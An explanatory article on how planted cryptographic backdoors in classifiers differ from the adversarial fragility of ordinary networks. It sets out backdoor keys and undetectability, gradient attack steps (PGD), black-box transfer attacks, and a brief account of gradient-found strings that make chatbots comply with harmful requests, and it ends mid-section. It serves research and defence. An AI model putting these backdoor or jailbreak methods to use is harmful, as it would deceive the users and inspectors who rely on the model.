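# Planted cryptographic backdoors and naturally arising adversarial vulnerability

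## Background: adversarial examples, backdoors and hard problems

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or loan applications into approvals and refusals. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using labeled examples. A network can classify nearly all ordinary inputs correctly and still give a wrong answer when someone changes one of them very slightly. Sometimes this happens because whoever trained the network hid a mechanism in it that reacts to a particular change, but networks that nobody has tampered with fail in much the same way.

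Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved that detecting a hidden backdoor can be as hard as solving certain mathematical problems, and that for some artificial tasks no efficient algorithm can learn a classifier that withstands small changes to its input. These results do not establish whether such hardness also explains the fragility of ordinary, unmodified networks.

### Adversarial examples and distance

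In their MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) define an adversarial example for a classifier M and an input x as a second input x′, within a chosen distance ε of x, with M(x′) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the correct label of x. The definition compares M(x′) with the correct label of x rather than that of x′, so M is guaranteed to be wrong about x′ only if ε is small enough that both inputs have the same correct label.

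The distance between two inputs can be measured by the number of coordinates that differ, by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), or by the largest change to any single coordinate. Turning one black pixel white is a tiny change by the first measure but a huge one by the third, while a faint tint over a whole photograph is huge by the first and tiny by the third. A classifier that withstands every change that is small under one measure may therefore fail on changes that are small under another.

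The ordinary error of M is the probability that M(x) ≠ f(x) when x comes from the usual distribution of inputs. Its robust error at distance ε is the probability that at least one x′ within ε of x has M(x′) ≠ f(x). Since x is within ε of itself, robust error is never lower than ordinary error. A classifier is robust if it stays correct on all inputs within ε of typical ones.

In an ordinary adversarial example, a classifier reacts to a change that should not matter. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring a change that might matter and producing almost the same output for two clearly different inputs. Such a pair is called a colliding pair or an invariance-based adversarial example, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call it a "semantic collision".

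### A linear classifier with 10,000 weights

A classifier can be fragile even if it is not a deep network and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one, and a linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight wᵢ of +1 or −1. The classifier computes the score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ and outputs its sign. Each term has variance one and the variances add, so the score has variance 10,000 and a typical size of √10,000 = 100.

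Moving every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises each term by 0.01 × wᵢ² = 0.01, and the score by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Moving every coordinate the other way lowers the score by 100. The score is nearly normally distributed, and about 68% of inputs have a score between −100 and 100. For all of these, a change of 0.01 per coordinate is enough to reverse the answer, so both answers occur within the permitted distance and one of them must be wrong. The robust error is therefore at least 68%, whatever the correct labels are and however low the ordinary error is. At 0.02 per coordinate, it is at least 95%.

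This change alters all 10,000 coordinates, so it is as large as possible when measured by the number of coordinates changed. Its Euclidean length is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, compared with about 100 for the input, and the largest change to any one coordinate is 0.01.

A random change of the same length barely moves the score. If a coin flip decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by 0.01, the 10,000 contributions mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. Testing the classifier with random noise would therefore greatly overstate its robustness. As the number of coordinates d increases, a directed change of ε per coordinate moves the score by εd, while the score itself grows only like √d. A change of about 1/√d per coordinate is therefore enough to offset the score. For a million coordinates, that is 0.001.

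The attacker needs only the signs of the weights, and the attack involves no secret or difficult computation. Anyone who can see the weights (white-box access) can write down the harmful change in a single pass. Someone who can only submit inputs and see scores, a form of black-box access, can raise one coordinate at a time and check whether the score rises or falls, which takes 10,001 queries.

The classifier in this toy example has a real weakness only if the correct label depends on something that a shift of 0.01 does not change, such as what a photograph shows. If the correct label were the sign of the score, the altered input would belong to the other class and the classifier would label it correctly.

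### Backdoors and their keys

A planted backdoor is a mechanism that someone puts into a network to change its output on inputs of their choice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds that its accuracy is fine. But the company knows how to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

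The formal definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, returns a classifier h. The dishonest one, Backdoor, returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key, bk. A third algorithm, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns a nearby x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer to the one it gave on x. If h̃ classified x correctly, x′ is an ordinary adversarial example. It differs from the linear case in how it is obtained, because Activate requires the key, while an attacker without the key has at most the network and its weights.

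The backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the output of Backdoor from the output of Train. Activated inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, since otherwise the drop in accuracy would reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish black-box undetectability, which holds against an inspector who can only query the classifier, from white-box undetectability, which is much stronger because it holds even against an inspector who has every weight. A backdoor may also be non-replicable, meaning that seeing some activated inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

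A saboteur can tamper with the training data, the training algorithm, the random numbers it uses, or the finished weights. In data poisoning, the saboteur only adds chosen labeled examples to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning can meet their standard of undetectability, because statistical methods for finding poisoned data exist. Their white-box constructions tamper only with the random numbers.

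### The cryptographic vocabulary

An algorithm is called efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n⁵. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient. The attackers and inspectors in these proofs are efficient algorithms that can also use randomness.

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that yields a given typical output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since no published method lets an ordinary computer efficiently recover the primes from the product.

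A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. In a secure scheme, someone without the secret key cannot efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

Two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts samples from either with almost the same probability. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random one. A test with unlimited computing power could tell them apart by trying every seed, since a generator that turns 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. Statistical indistinguishability is a stricter condition that requires the two distributions to be nearly the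 same, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, formed by all the whole-number combinations of a few basis vectors. Finding a very short nonzero vector in it seems extremely difficult when the basis is awkward. In a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), the task is to recover a secret vector from many linear equations that are each slightly off. Goldwasser and colleagues base one of their white-box backdoors on a variant, continuous LWE, and another on the difficulty of finding a planted cluster of mutually connected points in a random graph. Their black-box backdoor uses digital signatures.

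All of these hardness claims are assumptions. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, and no such proof is known. The theorems about backdoors are therefore conditional. They show how to convert an efficient detector into an efficient algorithm for the underlying problem, so if the problem is hard, no efficient detector exists.

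### How the assumptions stand in December 2026

In 2026, AI systems cast doubt on several hardness assumptions. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. They also said the findings are unrelated to the papers on lattices that Anthropic released on November 30.

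An outsider cannot tell from this which assumption has failed. Losing any one signature scheme, though, does little harm to a backdoor built on signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported, in July, an attack that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK. A saboteur who had planned to use it could switch to another scheme, and would run out of options only if one-way functions did not exist.

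The lattice papers are more relevant to the white-box backdoors. They give a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes cryptosystems faster. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to the power log n, which is more than any polynomial and far less than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded just before the release that the structured versions of LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the generic ones were "apparently still standing". The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members had seen the results two weeks early, reached a compatible view. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and counts other results in the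 same papers as evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. Continuous LWE is defined without the kind of algebraic structure that the new algorithm exploits, so the backdoor based on it belongs with the safer, unstructured cases.

Even for structured lattices, the attack is far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that it is useful only when the algebraic structure has an extremely large degree, whereas standardized schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest standard parameters.

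The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be satisfied takes time exponential in n, has been refuted. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation on October 26, 2026. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm that attains the main bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. According to CIRG, the refutation has nonetheless led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices. These attacks are still far slower than polynomial time, the threshold that matters for the backdoor theorems.

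Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denies that cryptography's foundations are crumbling and argues that confidence in a cryptosystem should come from its surviving serious attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her assessment of lattices agrees with CIRG's. The assumptions behind the backdoor proofs have no publicly known break, although attempts to break them have become much stronger within a year. An undetectability theorem describes what happens as sizes grow, so it gives no guarantee for a network of a given size until someone calculates the bounds for that size.

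### Four questions behind the word "hard"

People call fragile networks a "hard" problem in at least four senses, and an answer in one sense seldom carries over to another.

Whether bad inputs exist depends on geometry and probability, not on computation. For the linear classifier, at least 68% of inputs have a bad input within 0.01 per coordinate, and this would be true even if nobody could find one.

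Whether someone can find adversarial examples depends on their computing power and access. For the linear classifier, finding one takes a single pass over the weights. At the other extreme, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a training algorithm that always returns a perfectly robust classifier, and an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm. Every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient attacker without the key can find one, because doing so would reveal that the classifier is not the robust one.

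Whether an inspector can detect tampering depends on how two training procedures compare, which is little evidence of how robust either resulting model is. If someone hid a backdoor in the linear classifier, the tampered and untampered versions might be impossible to tell apart, and both would be fragile. The backdoor key would add little, since anyone with the weights can already reverse most of the classifier's answers.

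Whether a robust classifier can be learned depends on all possible algorithms for a task, not on any particular network. Suppose the first coordinate alone determines the correct label in the linear example. A classifier that puts all its weight there has scores of typical size 1, so a change of 0.01 moves them by only 0.01 and reverses the answer on about 0.8% of inputs. A training procedure that spread its weights over all 10,000 coordinates would have produced a fragile classifier even though a far more robust one was easy to find. Theorists have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some artificial tasks a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find one from examples.

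## What attacks and experiments show about unmodified networks

Deep networks that nobody has tampered with can be as fragile as the linear classifier with 10,000 weights. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy when an attacker may change each image slightly. Its April 2026 listing for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, includes one network with ordinary training, which labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. The network's accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

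An explanation of this fragility also has to account for later findings from attacks and defenses. Attackers use gradients to quickly find image changes that fool a network. These changes often fool other networks too, and a single change can work on most images. Training on attacked images reduces these failures but leaves many.

### How a gradient attack works

Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network are enough to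 compute this gradient for every pixel.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss. If L(x, y) is the network's loss on image x with correct label y, each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

where α is the step size and Π keeps the image within the permitted distance ε of the original. In practice this means:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image in every pixel.
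2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all pixels in the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Evaluators often try several random starts and count the image as lost if any of them ends in a wrong label.

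The linear classifier's score has the same gradient at every input, so an attacker can find the worst permitted change in one large enough step. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the attacker alters the image, so the attacker has to recompute it.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked a small network that sorted grayscale images of clothing into ten classes with 91.61% accuracy. The attack could change each pixel by 0.1 of its range, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and took 20 steps from each of three random starts. After these 60 gradient computations per image, the network got none of the 10,000 test images right. Durgule also tracked single runs on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly, and found that wrong answers spiked right after the first step. This was one small network with a generous limit, but RobustBench also reports zero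 accuracy for a much larger network under a much smaller limit. For some networks with random weights, theorists have proved that a single gradient step is enough to change the answer.

An attack can fail on a network that still has adversarial examples. Some defenses make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing these examples, a problem called gradient masking. Evaluators therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients and only queries the network. Even AutoAttack can be too weak, which makes adversarial examples seem harder to find than they are. One network on RobustBench kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once evaluators added adversarial examples computed on the older network it was built from. Another network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more gradient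 run.

### Transfer and universal perturbations

Adversarial examples often work on networks the attacker has never had access to. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2014) first documented adversarial examples in deep networks, and found that examples computed for one network also fooled networks with other architectures or other training data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used this to attack a commercial classifier of handwritten digits. They queried the classifier, trained a substitute network on its answers, and computed adversarial examples for the substitute. The commercial classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

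Transfer must come from something that separately trained networks share, such as similar training data. It cannot come from the random initial weights, because these differ for each network.

A single perturbation can also change a network's answers on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built such perturbations by going through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the network's answer, they added the smallest further change that succeeded, then scaled the total back to the permitted size. They built one perturbation for each of six well-known networks, with a limit of 10/255 per color value, and each changed its network's answers on 77.8% to 93.7% of new photographs. The perturbation built for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the answers of every other network.

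The linear classifier also has a universal perturbation. The 0.01 shift that raises one input's score by 100 raises every input's score by the same amount, so an attacker can apply it without looking at the input. It reverses the answer for the roughly 34% of inputs that scored between −100 and 0.

### Adversarial training and current robust accuracy

The main defense is adversarial training. Each training step uses the attack to perturb a batch of images to raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Formally, adversarial training seeks weights that minimize the average, over training images, of the largest loss within ε of each image, which PGD estimates.

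The protection depends on the ε used in training. Durgule's clothing classifier, retrained against changes of 0.1, kept 72.98% accuracy under attacks of that size but only 8.35% under attacks of size 0.2. Retraining against changes of 0.2 raised accuracy under the larger attacks to 68.24%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.61% to 84.43%.

The best results on larger problems combine adversarial training with huge amounts of synthetic data. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench used 300 million synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly better result using synthetic images and a transformer, which is a different architecture. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leaderboard's best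 figure as 62.12%.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
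| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | Adversarially trained transformer | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high for that network. The network uses a technique called MeanSparse, and on CIFAR-10 an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered another network's score from 75.28% to 73.10%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a better ImageNet result, from training on a web-scale image collection, that beat the previous record by 11.4 points.

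Perfect scores may be out of reach at these limits. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work found that CIFAR-10 robustness rises with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. The best adversarially trained networks are still about 15 points below that level.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63%, without training on attacked images. Their network is made of coupled oscillators, which are units that rotate and pull their neighbors toward a consistent state. They first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another. The same pretraining gave an ordinary network almost no robustness. The oscillators start in random states, so the attack has to average gradients over many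 runs, and Habibi and colleagues do not treat their figure as directly comparable with the leaderboard's. They checked for gradient masking with black-box and transfer attacks. If the result holds against attacks designed for this architecture, it would mean that the data alone do not force networks to be as fragile as they usually are.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found average losses of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.52 on ImageNet. The CIFAR comparisons are approximate because only a related architecture was available for about half of the networks.

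Robust networks' class boundaries still differ from people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, on each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The low scores partly follow from the design, because each choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers, which fixes the average at 50%. In a fairer test, 17 robust classifiers not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

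### Multimodal and language models

Language models that accept images are vulnerable through the network that processes the image, called the image encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several encoders. With CLIP, a widely used encoder that was not adversarially trained, the score on one task fell from 75.46 to 28.4 under image changes of up to 4/255, and to 0 under one of the attacks at 8/255. With the most robust encoder, the score fell from 72.38 to 57.82 at 4/255 and to 37.60 under the same attack at 8/255. Robust training of the encoder therefore helps the whole system, but the score still drops by about a fifth at 4/255.

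Text has no measure of a small change as natural as those for images, so results about text attacks are harder to compare. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to find strings that made chatbots comply with many different harmful requests, including commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see. Such a string is plainly visible, but like the image perturbations, it works across many inputs and models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work on language models that found no consistent gain in robustness with size.

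### Predictive patterns in the perturbations

Perturbations look like noise to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether these perturbations carry information about the classes. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class at random, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

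The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a normally trained network. Because the new labels were random, they were unrelated to the visible content of the training images, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. In a stricter version, all the images in each class got the label of one other class, so a network that relied on visible content would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still got 43.7% right.

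Ilyas and colleagues concluded that natural images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that help predict the correct class but that small changes can alter. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so networks learn to use these patterns. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on others.

Some adversarial examples, however, exploit quirks of a single network. The standard attack happens to find perturbations that transfer between networks, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, altered it to find ones that do not. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with these, the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

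A second objection is that the perturbations were computed from a network that had already learned the classes, so they may reflect how that network stores its knowledge as well as what natural images contain. Gorton and Lewis (2025) interpret the experiment this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that an attack activates a mixture of useful features that overlap inside the network, and that a new network can learn from that mixture.

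### Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in a layer's output, which is a list of numbers. If the list has n numbers, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

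The drawback is interference, since activating one feature also slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and an attacker raises each of those by 0.05. Each contributes only 0.005 to the target, but together they contribute 0.5, half the target's value at full strength. The linear classifier failed in the same way, through many small contributions that added up in the same direction.

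Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because networks store more features when the features are rare. In networks with more superposition, a small change to the input generally caused a larger error in the reconstruction. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

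The amount of superposition only partly explained how vulnerable the networks were. Vulnerability dipped when networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the pattern of overlaps also matters.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so in such a network Gorton and Lewis could only test whether making it more robust reduces superposition. They took versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training, and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's output from a small number of features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust classifiers, as expected if they had less superposition. But this measure is indirect, and adversarial training might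 make a layer easier to reconstruct for other reasons. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. This is consistent with an attack that works through many small interferences, but it does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any perturbation. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to identify the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer. Attacks succeeded when that layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, but when it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested.

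Their formula for the best attack is δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ), where Wₑ maps the input to the narrow layer, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions of the original class and the target class in that layer. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions give about 0. A close match is expected because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, which PGD approximately follows. Adversarial examples disappeared in the wider network, which is better evidence that compression caused them.

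The same experiments suggest that attacks transfer when the structure of the training data leads separately trained networks to arrange their features similarly. When all the features in the data were independent, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data activated neighboring classes together in a fixed circular pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The networks started from different random weights in both cases, so the difference in transfer came from the data.

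Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same effect in image transformers. When a narrow layer left only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, overlaps between class directions predicted much of how attacks affected classes other than the source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. In transformers without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 under strong weight decay. The stronger penalty reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

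Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have enough dimensions to represent ten classes without overlap, yet they still fail almost completely under attack. Overlap between the final class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability, although overlap in earlier layers could be. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and accept that other mechanisms exist. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause. The toy models cannot settle this, because superposition is nearly the only thing that can go wrong in them.

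In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) argue for a different cause, that training all layers together leaves the classes poorly arranged inside the network. They instead train one layer at a time to keep each class compact and separate from the others. Their networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack, but the main tests used one-step gradient attacks and random noise on small grayscale images. These tests are weak evidence of robustness because random noise barely changed the linear classifier's score, and one-step attacks can miss adversarial examples that repeated steps find.

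### Easy to find and often shared

An attacker with a network's weights can usually find a natural weakness in a few dozen gradient computations, and the same weakness often appears in networks trained by other people. An efficient attacker could not use gradients to find a cryptographically hidden weakness, because otherwise the attacker would not need the key. If the key came from the random numbers of one training run, there would be no reason to expect a separately trained network to share the weakness.

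Attack experiments cannot rule out that a network also has hidden weaknesses, because some weaknesses may be impossible for any efficient attack to find. Nakkiran used an ordinary gradient method to find adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, so failure to transfer is not a sign of cryptography. A network that is easy to attack may still be hard to replace with a robust one. The failures that remain after adversarial training are consistent with this, but they could equally result from too little data, an unsuitable architecture or a poor training method.

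## Proofs that unmodified networks are fragile

Attack experiments show that ordinary networks are fragile but don't explain why. Theorists have proved several results that partly explain it without any cryptographic assumption. Some proofs use only the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and some assume that the weights are random. Others show that gradient training on simple data produces a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

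### Errors close to almost every input

Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, each an independent fair coin flip, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain why almost every string is then within a small multiple of √n bit flips of an error. If the set of errors E has probability µ(E), an inequality due to Michel Talagrand guarantees that the share of strings within b flips of E is at least

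1 − e^(−b²/n) / µ(E).

With 10,000 bits and µ(E) = 0.01, at least 98.7% of strings are within 300 bit flips of an error. Those flips change at most 3% of the bits, and this percentage shrinks as the number of bits n grows.

The reason, known as concentration of measure, is easiest to see from D(x), the number of flips needed to turn a string x into the nearest error:

1. Flipping one bit of x changes D(x) by at most 1.
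2. A quantity with this property rarely strays more than a few multiples of √n from its average, because the effects of many independent bits mostly cancel.
3. D(x) is 0 for every error, and errors make up 1% of strings. An outcome that common cannot be far from the average, so the average is at most about 1.5√n, or 152 flips for 10,000 bits.
4. D(x) also rarely rises far above its average, so almost every string is within a few multiples of √n of an error.

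For example, 10,000 random bits contain 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A classifier that fails only on strings with fewer than 4,884 ones is wrong about 1% of the time. Yet a string with 5,000 ones is 117 bit flips from an error, and about 95% of strings are within 200 flips of one.

The argument covers most inputs but not all, and it gives no method for finding the nearby errors. It also requires independent coordinates, which photographs lack because neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, cites similar results by Fawzi and colleagues and by Mahloujifar and colleagues for points spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, but photographs are not distributed that way either.

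A more basic problem is that the inequality holds for any set of strings, not just for errors. If two classes each contain at least 1% of the strings, almost every string is within 300 flips of both. Even a perfect classifier would correctly change its answer after a few hundred well-chosen flips, so neither a classifier nor a person can be robust at that distance on such data. But people still recognize photographs after small changes, so concentration of measure cannot fully explain why image classifiers are fragile.

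### Networks with random weights

Many theorems show that networks are already fragile before training, when their weights are usually random. Take a fixed input x with d coordinates and Euclidean length ‖x‖, and draw the weights from a normal distribution. With high probability, some change to x of length about ‖x‖/√d reverses the sign of the network's output.

The linear classifier with 10,000 weights fits this rule, since its inputs had length 100 and a change of length 1, or 1%, was enough. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so 1/√d is about 1.8%. Theorists cannot prove a much smaller distance in general, because a random linear classifier requires a relative change of about 1/√d.

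*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) traces how the result was extended to more architectures. The early theorems concern fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. They mostly use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant (the bias) and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

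In 2020, Daniely and Shacham proved the result for such networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. They also showed that following the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Bubeck and colleagues then proved that in two-layer networks a single gradient step is enough to find one. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another, and Montanari and Wu removed the condition on width.

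A single step works because a random network behaves almost like a linear one over the short distance that matters. The proof by Daniely and Mehalel rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability for a network H and an input x:

- The output is small: |H(x)| is at most some constant a.
- The gradient is not small: its length at x is at least some constant C.
- The gradient is nearly constant: within a distance of 2a/C from x, it changes by at most C/3.

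Suppose H(x) is positive and an attacker takes one straight step against the gradient. The output initially falls at a rate of at least C, and because the gradient changes by at most C/3, the rate stays at or above 2C/3. After a step of length 2a/C, the output has fallen by at least 4a/3, and since it started no higher than a, it is now negative. The constants a and C do not grow with the number of coordinates d, while the length of a typical input grows like √d, so the step is about 1/√d of the input's length.

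Daniely and Mehalel proved this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Their theorem gives a success probability of at least 95%, but its conditions rule out most practical image classifiers. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but not its smooth variants. The number of channels (values per position) must also start reasonably large and not grow much between layers, whereas image classifiers usually start with three color channels and expand to dozens in the first layer.

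Daniely had earlier proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, including ones with ReLU neurons, without showing how to find them. The proof is simplest when every neuron computes an odd function, for which σ(−z) = −σ(z). Replacing x with −x then reverses the sign of the output, so half of all rotations of x get a positive output and half get a negative one. The random first-layer weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so x can be treated as a randomly chosen rotation. In high dimensions, any set that contains half of the rotations is close to nearly all of them, just as the error set was close to nearly all bit strings. So x is probably close to an input whose output has the opposite sign.

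This version allows any number of later layers of any width, as long as they are independent of the first. But the distance shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, so the guarantee is vacuous for a layer that reads only three color values per pixel.

All these theorems show that networks are fragile before training. They do not apply to trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, which breaks the theorems' assumptions. This happens even in a network with random features, where the first layer stays random, because training fits the later weights to that layer's output.

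### Why training can prefer a fragile network

Theorists who want to blame training need data on which a robust network exists, so the classes must be far apart. They usually study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a two-layer network

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

whose sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1.

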